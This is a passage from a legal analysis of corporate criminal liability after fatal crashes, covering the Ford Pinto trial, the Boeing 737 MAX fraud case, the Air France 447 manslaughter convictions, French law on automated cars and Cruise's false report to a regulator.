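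Ford's other main defence concerned the speed of the impact. Cosentino argued that the Pinto was moving and that the van was going 15 to 35 mph faster. Ford argued that the Pinto had stopped and that the van hit it at more than 55 mph. Ford's first witness, hospital orderly Levi Woodard, testified that Judy Ulrich had told him before she died that she had stopped to pick up her fuel cap.

The speed mattered because Cosentino had to prove that Ford's conduct caused the deaths. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer, testified that the Pinto's body could protect its occupants in a rear impact at 40 to 50 mph, but that Ford had designed the fuel tank to withstand only 20 mph to save money. If Cosentino's figures were right, a better tank might have saved the women. A defence witness said that no small car of the time could take a 50 mph impact without leaking fuel. If Ford's figures were right,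 a prompt repair would probably have made no difference.

The jurors' first vote was eight to four for acquittal, according to press reports collected in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025). They acquitted Ford on all counts on 13 March 1980. Some said afterwards that the Pinto was unsafe but that the evidence was too weak to convict, and the foreman said he wouldn't buy one. He also said a few jurors had felt "shortchanged" by how little evidence the judge let them see. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about whether Ford was reckless when it designed the car, which the jury did not have to decide.

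Civil juries could consider the design. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978 over another Pinto fire, but the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. The plaintiffs in the Indiana crash received $7,500 each.

### The cost-benefit memo

Many people know the Pinto for a memo in which Ford supposedly calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the car. The story comes largely from *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), which reported that Ford delayed improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis found them unprofitable.

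Ford staff prepared the memo in 1973 for federal regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It did not address whether to fix the Pinto, whose problem was rear impacts. The memo covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks, a year's sales for the whole industry. At $11 a vehicle, the changes would have cost $137 million, compared with a benefit of $49.5 million from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious injuries. The figure of $200,000 per death was the regulators' estimate of the cost to society, not what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits.

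In *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980), the law professor Richard Epstein argued that even a calculation about the Pinto itself would not have proved recklessness. Civil courts tell manufacturers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and he thought it would be unfair for criminal courts to treat the same calculation as proof of guilt. In his view, prosecutors should have to show that Ford's own staff believed the car was unreasonably dangerous and sold it anyway.

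Epstein is right that a manufacturer can't avoid trading cost against safety, since it could always spend more on safety. But his test would make it very hard to convict a company whose engineers had persuaded themselves that a bad design was acceptable. The test also concerns the decision to sell the car in 1973. By the summer of 1978 Ford knew that federal investigators considered the fuel system defective, and an honest calculation made five years earlier would not excuse a slow recall.

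### How MCAS contributed to the 737 MAX crashes

To save fuel, Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model had. The engines' size and position made the nose pitch up during a tight, high-speed turn that airline passengers would never experience but that mattered for certification. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by automatically adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

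The MCAS software originally worked only at high speeds, between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which includes the speeds just after take-off. Each plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The pilots kept raising the nose and MCAS kept pushing it down, more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed minutes after take-off and killed 157. The United States grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

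Before the first crash, pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because requiring simulator sessions would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group set the training requirement. Boeing had told the group in 2015 that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, and the group provisionally approved the cheaper training in August 2016 on that understanding.

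That November, one of Boeing's technical pilots found in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that the two men then hid the change from the group and had it delete MCAS from its report on the plane.

### Why prosecutors charged fraud

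In a 2024 court filing, the Justice Department called conspiracy to defraud the United States the "most serious readily provable offense". Jurisdiction was the first of several obstacles to a homicide charge. The United States has no general federal homicide offence, and the federal murder and manslaughter statutes apply mainly in places under special federal control, such as military bases and American aircraft. Both planes belonged to foreign airlines and crashed abroad. Washington State, where Boeing assembled the planes, might have claimed jurisdiction over decisions made there, but no state prosecutor is known to have tried.

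Prosecutors would also have struggled to find one person at Boeing with the necessary state of mind about the deaths. The technical pilots had misled the FAA about training, but someone who does that to save airlines money may still believe the plane is safe. Other employees had told the FAA staff who certified the aircraft about MCAS's wider range, so those employees would be harder to accuse of hiding a danger.

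The fraud charge did not require proof that Boeing had caused anyone's death. In a homicide trial, its lawyers could have blamed the faulty sensors, the airlines' maintenance and the crews. Their argument would have been stronger for the Ethiopian crash, because by then Boeing had told airlines how to respond if the stabiliser moved unexpectedly.

Causation was probably the least serious of these obstacles. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who handled the case in Fort Worth, held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the victims' families, according to the case page *United States v. The Boeing Company*. But he was deciding whether the families counted as crime victims, and they did not have to prove the harm beyond a reasonable doubt. A French court has since convicted Airbus of manslaughter over a 2009 crash. American federal prosecutors have continued to focus on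 deception, as in the case of the robotaxi company Cruise, which filed a false report.

### From deferred prosecution to dismissal

The 2021 agreement suspended the charge for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion. Of this, $243.6 million, less than a tenth, was a criminal penalty. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimated saving from avoiding simulator training and was the lowest fine that federal sentencing guidelines recommended. A Florida jury later ordered Tesla to pay almost the same amount over one death and one serious injury.

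| Agreement | Criminal outcome for Boeing | Money | Oversight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | Admits the facts; charge suspended | $243.6m penalty, $1.77bn for airlines, $500m for families | Boeing reports to the Justice Department | The Department declares a breach in May 2024 |
| Plea agreement, July 2024 | Pleads guilty | Another $243.6m fine, $455m for compliance and safety | Independent monitor | O'Connor rejects it in December 2024 |
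| Non-prosecution agreement, May 2025 | No conviction | About $1.1bn, including another $243.6m fine and $444.5m for families | Consultant chosen by Boeing | O'Connor dismisses the charge in November 2025 |

Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who had written about lying to the regulators, was the only person prosecuted. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing. In March 2022 a Fort Worth jury acquitted him of defrauding the company's airline customers.

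Two years later the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor and partly because the Department's diversity policy would have affected the selection. The Department next offered a non-prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge unless Boeing broke the new terms.

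Some families supported the deal and others wanted a trial. The opponents said it let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction and left the company without independent oversight. They also objected that prosecutors had signed it before asking the judge to dismiss the charge, which left him little to review. They had earlier sought a fuller public account of the crashes. In their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives asked the court to add to the 55 facts that Boeing and the government had agreed on.

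The Justice Department replied that the agreement guaranteed the maximum fine, more compensation and better compliance, whereas a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment. It cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence of the risk. Boeing (2024) had also suggested it might get the charge dismissed by arguing that it had complied with the 2021 agreement.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge O'Connor called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious". Boeing had signed a confession covering every element of the crime, promised not to dispute it at trial, and agreed that the Department of Justice alone would decide whether Boeing had breached their agreement. Forkner's acquittal was weak evidence about Boeing's chances because he had blamed the company's culture, a defence that Boeing could hardly use.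 O'Connor still dismissed the charge, since he found no bad faith and could not refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

The families appealed under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors. O'Connor had ruled in 2023 that the Department violated that right by negotiating the 2021 agreement without them, but he gave them no remedy. On 31 March, three Fifth Circuit judges rejected the families' petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement and that the Act gave the court no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

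The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling created a "mootness" loophole for corporate defendants (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). They have a point, since prosecutors negotiated the first deal unlawfully and Boeing's own breach then made that deal impossible to challenge. The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No petition to the Supreme Court is known.

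Civil claims have continued. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer killed on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The $500 million fund from 2021 averaged about $1.4 million for each person killed, though families who took money from it could still sue.

### Respondeat superior

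Federal prosecutors could charge Boeing over the conduct of two employees under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the doctrine behind the federal courts' broad view of corporate crime. The Supreme Court extended it from civil to criminal law in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates. A company can be guilty even if its senior managers did not know about the employee's crime, and even if the employee broke company rules.

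Boeing's admissions easily showed that the two men had acted within their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. Technical pilots dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group as part of their work, and cheaper training helped to sell planes. But the doctrine also narrowed the case, because the company was liable only for the crime its employees had committed. The 2021 agreement attributed the misconduct to two employees, without help from senior management, and gave this as a reason not to appoint a monitor. The charge did not cover the decisions to extend MCAS and let it rely on one sensor.

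In the Ford case, too, prosecutors needed someone whose recklessness they could attribute to the company. Epstein argued that if Ford was guilty, some of its officers and engineers must have been guilty as well and could have gone to prison. Harold MacDonald, the Pinto's chief engineer, testified that he had put the tank where he thought it was safest, as far as possible from the passengers. A juror who believed him would have struggled to find that he knew the design was unreasonably dangerous.

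### Adding up what employees know

Some lawyers would go further and treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows all of it. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. It reasoned that a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing up its work.

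Other courts have resisted this idea, especially where a crime or civil wrong requires an intention to deceive. The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Fort Worth court, held in a 2004 securities fraud case that at least one individual must have the guilty state of mind. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the theory in a false claims case in 2010. The objection is that combining harmless facts known to several innocent people does not establish an intention to deceive.

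The Boeing case shows where this dispute would matter. When the FAA group provisionally approved the cheaper training in August 2016, Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and its technical pilots knew that the group believed otherwise. On the facts Boeing admitted, nobody yet knew both things. If a court combined the employees' knowledge, it would treat Boeing as knowing that the FAA was relying on false information, but that would not show that anyone meant to deceive the agency. After the simulator session in November, one pilot knew both facts, so prosecutors no longer needed to combine what different employees knew. Knowledge was also divided within the FAA, where the certification staff knew about MCAS's wider range but the training staff did not.

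A homicide charge based on recklessness would have faced the same difficulty. Prosecutors could have combined one employee's knowledge of the single sensor with another's knowledge that pilots did not know about MCAS. Together these facts show a serious danger, but recklessness requires someone to recognise the danger and disregard it. Criminal negligence suits such a case better, because the question is whether the company should have put the facts together.

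The case for recklessness is stronger for the Ethiopian crash. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing knew that MCAS had activated during the flight and began working on changes, yet the planes kept flying for more than four months. Its best defence would have been that the FAA allowed them to fly. After the first crash, the agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Epstein had made a similar point about the Pinto, asking why federal officials who approved the design were not as guilty as Ford. That argument helps Boeing less than Ford, because Boeing had misled part of the agency about how MCAS worked.

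## France: the Air France 447 convictions and the law on automated cars

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary homicide over the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. American prosecutors never charged Boeing with homicide over the 737 MAX crashes, but in France ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company of involuntary homicide. Since 2021 the offence has also covered makers of automated cars, for deaths that happen while their software is driving.

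### The loss of Flight 447

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals, probably from the surrounding clouds, blocked its probes. The flight computers received conflicting speeds, so they rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer safeguards. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, said they had reacted "as designed". In the new mode, nothing stopped the pilots from raising the nose so far that the plane stalled.

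The false speed readings lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The correct response was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until accurate readings returned.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The 32-year-old copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane lost speed as it climbed towards 38,000 feet. His more experienced colleague said "we've lost the speeds" within 11 seconds and told him several times to descend, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable speeds.

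Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling up. After 54 seconds the warning stopped, although the plane was still stalled, because the computers treated the angle readings as invalid once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

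The captain came back after about a minute and a half, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall. The plane was falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute when it hit the sea, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died. Searchers did not find the wreck until April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and raised the flight recorders the following month.

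### The accusations

Other Air France crews had reported iced probes in 2008 and 2009. Airbus and the airline had decided to switch to a different model of probe, and Air France fitted it to the first of its planes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

Airbus was accused of underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and of failing to warn airlines urgently and help them train their crews. It had classed a loss of speed readings as "major", the level below "hazardous", because it assumed pilots would quickly diagnose and handle the problem. Europe's aviation regulator had reviewed the icing incidents, agreed with the classification and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

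Air France was accused of failing to train its pilots for iced probes and failing to tell them what they needed to know. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings the previous winter, but neither had any high-altitude practice in the procedure or in flying the plane by hand.

### Involuntary homicide

A person commits involuntary homicide in France by causing a death through clumsiness, inattention, negligence or a breach of a safety duty set by law or regulation. The lapse does not have to be gross. An individual faces up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The maximum fine for a company is five times that, €225,000.

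Under Article 121-3 of the Penal Code, an individual who directly causes a death can be guilty through ordinary negligence. An individual who only helped create the situation that led to the death, or failed to prevent it, is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. This stricter test for indirect causes does not protect companies. Parliament introduced it in 2000, after courts had convicted mayors over accidents they had little to do with.

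Only the two companies, Air France and Airbus, stood trial. The pilots of Flight 447 were the direct cause of the crash, so ordinary negligence would have been enough to convict them, but they were dead. An Airbus engineer who had rated the severity of the probe failure too low would have been an indirect cause, and prosecutors would have had to prove the graver fault. Airbus was also an indirect cause, but because it is a company, ordinary negligence was enough to convict it.

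When the defendant is a large organisation, this rule removes much of the difficulty that American prosecutors faced with Boeing. French prosecutors still have to connect the failure to someone with authority, because a company is guilty only of offences that its governing bodies or representatives committed on its behalf. But they don't have to find a manager who recognised the danger, or combine what different employees knew.

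Article 121-3 protects front-line workers less than managers. A safety driver like Rafaela Vasquez, who directly fails to prevent a collision, would risk conviction for an ordinary lapse, while the manager who decided to put her in the car alone would probably be protected. French law compensates for this by making it easier to convict the manager's employer.

### Acquittal and conviction

The case took almost 17 years. The investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019, but an appeal chamber reversed them on 12 May 2021 and ordered a trial, according to the chronology published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). When that trial ended in December 2022, the prosecutors said a conviction was "impossible", as Firstpost's *France* reported.

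The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023, although it found that both had been negligent. Airbus had failed to replace the type of probe involved in earlier incidents and had not combined reports from different airlines, which would have revealed a pattern. It had also withheld information from operators. The cockpit display gave pilots less detail about the failure than the plane automatically sent to engineers on the ground. Air France had not done enough to tell its pilots about the earlier incidents.

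None of this was enough for a conviction, because the court could not be certain that any of it had caused the crash. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," Judge Sylvie Daunis said, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). The companies remained liable to pay compensation. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, described the result as "responsible, but not guilty".

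Ten days later, the public prosecutor's office appealed against the acquittal that prosecutors had requested. It wanted to let "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" play out, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). By the end of the second trial, in November 2025, prosecutors had instead asked for the maximum fine.

The appeal court imposed that fine on both companies. The table lists the six faults the court found and why it thought each had contributed to the deaths, as set out in the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026).

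| Company | Fault | Contribution to the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No general cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure | A message in the first seconds would have let the crew react correctly |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure before the crash | The crew could have used it, and the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | Rating the probe failure "major" | The regulator could not order corrective action, and the plane was not grounded |
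| Airbus | Silence and delay in informing airlines | Airlines put off essential decisions about training |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew did not know how to respond |
| Air France | Poor handling of crews' reports of icing | Pilots did not get the information they needed |

### Two views of causation

Both courts found negligence and agreed that its link to the deaths had to be certain, but they applied that requirement differently. The trial court seems to have asked whether the crash would have happened anyway, which nobody can know because it depends on how two startled pilots would have behaved with better training or a better display. The appeal court held that each fault had made an "indirect but certain" contribution to creating the situation in which the 228 people died. This is much easier to establish, because a court can find that poor training left a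 crew unprepared without having to decide whether good training would have saved them.

The appeal court's wording follows Article 121-3, which treats helping to create a dangerous situation as a way of causing a death. But if any contribution counts, the requirement of certainty excludes very little. The regulator, for example, also contributed by leaving the old probes in service. The court answered that Airbus's rating had deprived the regulator of the grounds to act. The case against Boeing also involved influence on a regulator's decision, but it concerned deceit, whereas the French judges convicted Airbus of negligence.

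Some of the six faults are more convincing as causes than others. The missing cockpit message is one of the weaker ones, because a copilot announced the loss of the speed readings within seconds. A message might have prompted him to call for the relevant procedure, but it would mostly have told him what he already knew. The missing stall procedure has a similar weakness, since a crew must recognise a stall before it can use the procedure. The court's best answer is that practising the procedure would also have taught the pilots to recognise a stall.

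Training is the strongest of the six. BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable speeds, and that the industry's feedback systems had not detected this. When many crews make the same omission, the cause is more likely to be their airlines' training than the clumsiness of one pair of copilots. But the defence can also use this evidence, because the earlier crews had flown with the same kind of probes, often without applying the procedure, and had landed safely. Flight 447 differed from those incidents in that the copilot decided to pull up and kept pulling up.

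The companies' main defence was that the pilots alone had caused the crash. The appeal court rejected this and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes well beyond the accident report, which describes a sequence of six events, five of them things the crew did or failed to do. However, the investigators explained the crew's behaviour by the lack of high-altitude training, the absence of a clear display, and stall warnings that pilots could easily mistake or ignore. These explanations overlap considerably with the court's list. A mistake that proper training is meant to prevent is a poor reason to excuse whoever failed to provide that training, but this argument falls well short of showing that the pilots bore no responsibility.

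### The companies' appeals and the size of the fine

Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the convictions are not final. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial, but it did not mention that prosecutors had asked for a conviction at the second trial. Air France pointed out that judges had already ruled out its criminal liability twice, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

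The Court of Cassation reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. It could consider, for example, whether a contribution to a dangerous situation is a certain enough cause of death. If it overturns the judgment, it may send the case back for a third trial, a possibility Jakubowicz acknowledged in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). No ruling is known so far.

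Each company was fined €225,000, which is less than €1,000 for every person killed. Either company earns €225,000 in revenue in a few minutes. Boeing's criminal penalty in 2021, which came without a conviction, was more than 900 times as large. The cost of a €225,000 fine cannot deter a manufacturer, since replacing the probes across a fleet would cost far more.

The families had pursued a mainly symbolic penalty from the start, according to DW's *France* (2023). They wanted a court to find the companies guilty. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son and leads the victims' association, said after the appeal ruling that "justice has absolutely been done" and that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". She asked the companies to drop their appeals, which she called "procedural harassment".

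### Prosecution and safety reporting

Many people in aviation think that prosecuting people over accidents makes flying more dangerous. Pilots, mechanics and engineers report their own mistakes and near misses on the understanding that the reports are for preventing accidents, not punishing people. If a report may end up in a criminal file, they have a reason to leave things out. In 2006 a group of aviation bodies, including Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society and France's air and space academy, signed a joint resolution opposing criminal cases over accidents except for sabotage and wilful or especially reckless misconduct. The accident investigators at the BEA likewise work only to improve safety, and under European law their recommendations create no presumption of blame.

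The Air France case gives this objection some support. The appeal court relied on the safety reports that the airline's crews had filed about iced probes, because they showed that the airline had known of the problem and handled it badly. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that engineers should write down fewer of their concerns. France's low threshold makes this worse, because ordinary negligence covers the everyday errors that reporting systems are meant to collect. The 2006 resolution would still let prosecutors act on extreme misconduct.

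On the other hand, the court punished an airline for failing to act on reports, not anyone for filing one, which gives other airlines a reason to read their reports more carefully. European law requires airlines to run a reporting system, so they can't simply stop collecting reports. The pilots' union SNPL, whose members write many of the reports, welcomed the convictions in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). The union had an interest in seeing blame move from the pilots to the companies, but it would have had little reason to welcome the convictions if it expected its members to be prosecuted next.

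The risk is probably greater for internal engineering notes than for pilots' reports. Rating a failure as "major" or "hazardous" requires judgement. An engineer who argues in writing for the higher rating creates evidence against the company if managers choose the lower one. Nobody seems to have measured whether engineers at Airbus have become more guarded.

The prosecution also came too late to contribute much to safety. Investigators had published all 41 of their recommendations, on subjects from pilot training to underwater locator beacons, almost 14 years before the conviction. Analysts told Insurance Journal that the ruling was unlikely to change how regulators see the crash.

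### The 2021 ordinance on automated cars

French law normally makes drivers criminally responsible for offences they commit at the wheel. An ordinance of April 2021 changed this for cars with automated driving systems. The Highway Code, as reproduced in Legifrance's *Code de la route* (2022), no longer holds the driver responsible for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres while the system is in control and operating within its conditions of use. Britain has since adopted a similar immunity.

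The driver becomes responsible again when they take back control, fail to take over in time after a takeover request, or ignore a police order or the priority of an emergency vehicle. This last rule applies even while the software is driving, so a driver who is reading when an officer signals the car to stop can be at fault for not noticing.

While the system is driving, the manufacturer takes on some of the driver's legal liability. It must pay the fines for minor traffic offences such as speeding. If the car kills or injures someone, the manufacturer or its European representative is criminally liable for the same involuntary offences as a driver, but only if a court finds a fault within the meaning of Article 121-3. The government's English summary, Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021), omits this condition, so the manufacturer appears to be liable whenever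 the system is on.

Under this condition, a careful manufacturer whose car kills a pedestrian in a situation that no reasonable testing would have revealed has committed no offence. But ordinary negligence is enough to convict a manufacturer, as it was for Airbus, because manufacturers are companies. Plausible examples of such negligence include releasing a software update without testing it at night, or ignoring reports from other cars that the system had missed pedestrians. An individual engineer who made the same mistake would normally be only an indirect cause of the death, and so could be convicted only if the graver fault were proved.

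Causation may be easier to prove for an automated car than it was for Flight 447. When software drives a car into a pedestrian, engineers can run the corrected software on the recorded sensor data and see whether it would have braked, so the court does not have to guess how a startled human would have reacted to a better warning. Volvo did something similar when it simulated the Tempe crash with its own braking system.

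The penalties are still small for a large company. A driver who causes a death through ordinary negligence faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, and a company can be fined up to five times that, or €375,000. In July 2025 Parliament created a separate offence of road homicide for drivers who kill in aggravating circumstances, such as being drunk, holding a phone or exceeding the speed limit by at least 30 km/h. It carries up to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine, or ten years and €150,000 if there are two or more aggravating circumstances. A death without any such circumstance remains involuntary homicide, according to the explanatory note from the Assemblée nationale.

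*Loi no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l'homicide routier* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2025) also extended the manufacturer's liability to road homicide, without specifying how it would work. Most of the ten aggravating circumstances, such as drunkenness or the loss of a driving licence, make no sense for a carmaker. Two that might apply are speeding by 30 km/h or more and deliberately breaching a specific safety rule.

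### A handover on the motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself at 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic. The driver does not have to be ready to carry out every manoeuvre, but must stay in a fit state and position to take over when signalled. Falling asleep is therefore a minor offence in itself, punishable by a small fine. Then it starts to rain hard, the system reaches the limit of its conditions of use, and it signals the driver to take over.

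The driver then has a "transition period" in which to respond, after which the car must stop as safely as it can. Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret no 2021-873 du 29 juin 2021* (2021) defines this period but does not set its length, which depends on the conditions of use that the manufacturer writes for the system. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems generally require at least ten seconds. In ten seconds, the car would cover about 167 metres at a steady 60 km/h.

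| Time after the request | What happens | Who may be guilty of involuntary homicide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The car is still driving itself and hits a road worker | The manufacturer, if it was at fault |
| 7 seconds | The driver took the wheel a second ago and swerves into a motorcyclist | The driver, if negligent |
| 13 seconds | The driver is asleep; the car is stopping in its lane and a motorcyclist runs into it | The driver, and possibly the manufacturer |

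At four seconds, the driver cannot be prosecuted for the collision, even if a more alert person would already have taken over. The manufacturer might be at fault because the system should have detected the rain and requested a takeover sooner.

The collision at seven seconds is the hardest to judge. The driver can be prosecuted because their responsibility returned as soon as they took control, but a court would still have to find negligence. Someone who has had one second at the wheel after reading a book may have reacted as well as anyone could. But if the swerve was careless, the driver could be convicted for an ordinary lapse, because they directly caused the death. Drivers who respond promptly therefore take on the legal risk earlier than those who use the whole ten seconds, which gives drivers a reason to delay in an emergency.

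At 13 seconds the transition period has expired and the sleeping driver is responsible again, although the software is still controlling the car. The driver's fault is easy to prove. The manufacturer may be guilty too if it was careless to design the manoeuvre so that the car stops in a live lane, since the Code does not limit liability to one of them.

The seven-second case closely resembles Flight 447. The automation met conditions it could not handle and disconnected, and the person who took over made things worse within seconds. The article on manufacturers' liability would not apply, because it covers only the time when the system is driving. But Airbus's conviction also concerned what a crew did after the automation disconnected, and it was for the general offence of involuntary homicide. If the Court of Cassation upholds the conviction, prosecutors could use the same reasoning against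 a carmaker whose takeover alert was confusing, or which told its customers too little about how to respond.

Any such case would depend on knowing who was in control at each second. French law requires automated cars to record this and gives senior police officers access to the data after a crash that injures someone. The law also makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping the data intact, even though the manufacturer may be the defendant.

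## Cruise in San Francisco: whom to charge when a car has no driver

In France, a carmaker can be guilty of involuntary homicide if its negligence causes a death while its software is driving. American states have no equivalent rule, and no American court appears to have decided who commits the crime, if anyone does, when a car with an empty driver's seat kills someone through its own error. The closest case so far is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. The crash led to a criminal charge against Cruise, but only over what it told a regulator.

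### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. the woman entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light and paused in the path of a Nissan Sentra. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled. Police found that both the driver and the woman had broken traffic laws but that the driver was "most at fault", according to a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a state regulator.

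The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some collisions. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, traced this to several errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and miscalculated the car's own position. It classified the impact as a side collision, so the car moved off at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that something was wrong and stayed put. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month and told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary.

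### The false report

Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The leaders planned to show regulators a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". During a videoconference with NHTSA, technical problems stopped the part that showed the dragging from playing, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Cruise also left it out of a written report filed that afternoon, which was required to cover events after the crash, and out of another report ten days after the crash. According to NHTSA, Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after California suspended its permit.

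In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The agreement required the company to pay a $500,000 fine, introduce a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, so the programme had little left to cover.

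The admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. The best evidence for the company is that it sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But prosecutors did not have to prove a cover-up, because a company that knowingly files a false report to influence an investigation commits the offence even if it discloses the truth elsewhere. Cruise also had a motive to influence accounts of the crash, because early press coverage had wrongly blamed its car for the first impact. In the small hours, one of its vice presidents asked for a clip that showed the woman landing in front of the car, adding "and then cut it there". Quinn Emanuel found that staff did not show that clip to regulators.

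The law firm's finding has weaknesses. The firm did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but quoted none of General Motors'. On the other hand, a company may admit to a charge it could have fought when the fine is only $500,000.

As with Boeing, prosecutors brought charges over the deception and left the physical harm to other areas of law, so nobody was charged over the dragging itself. Britain has since created specific offences for companies that give false safety information about self-driving cars.

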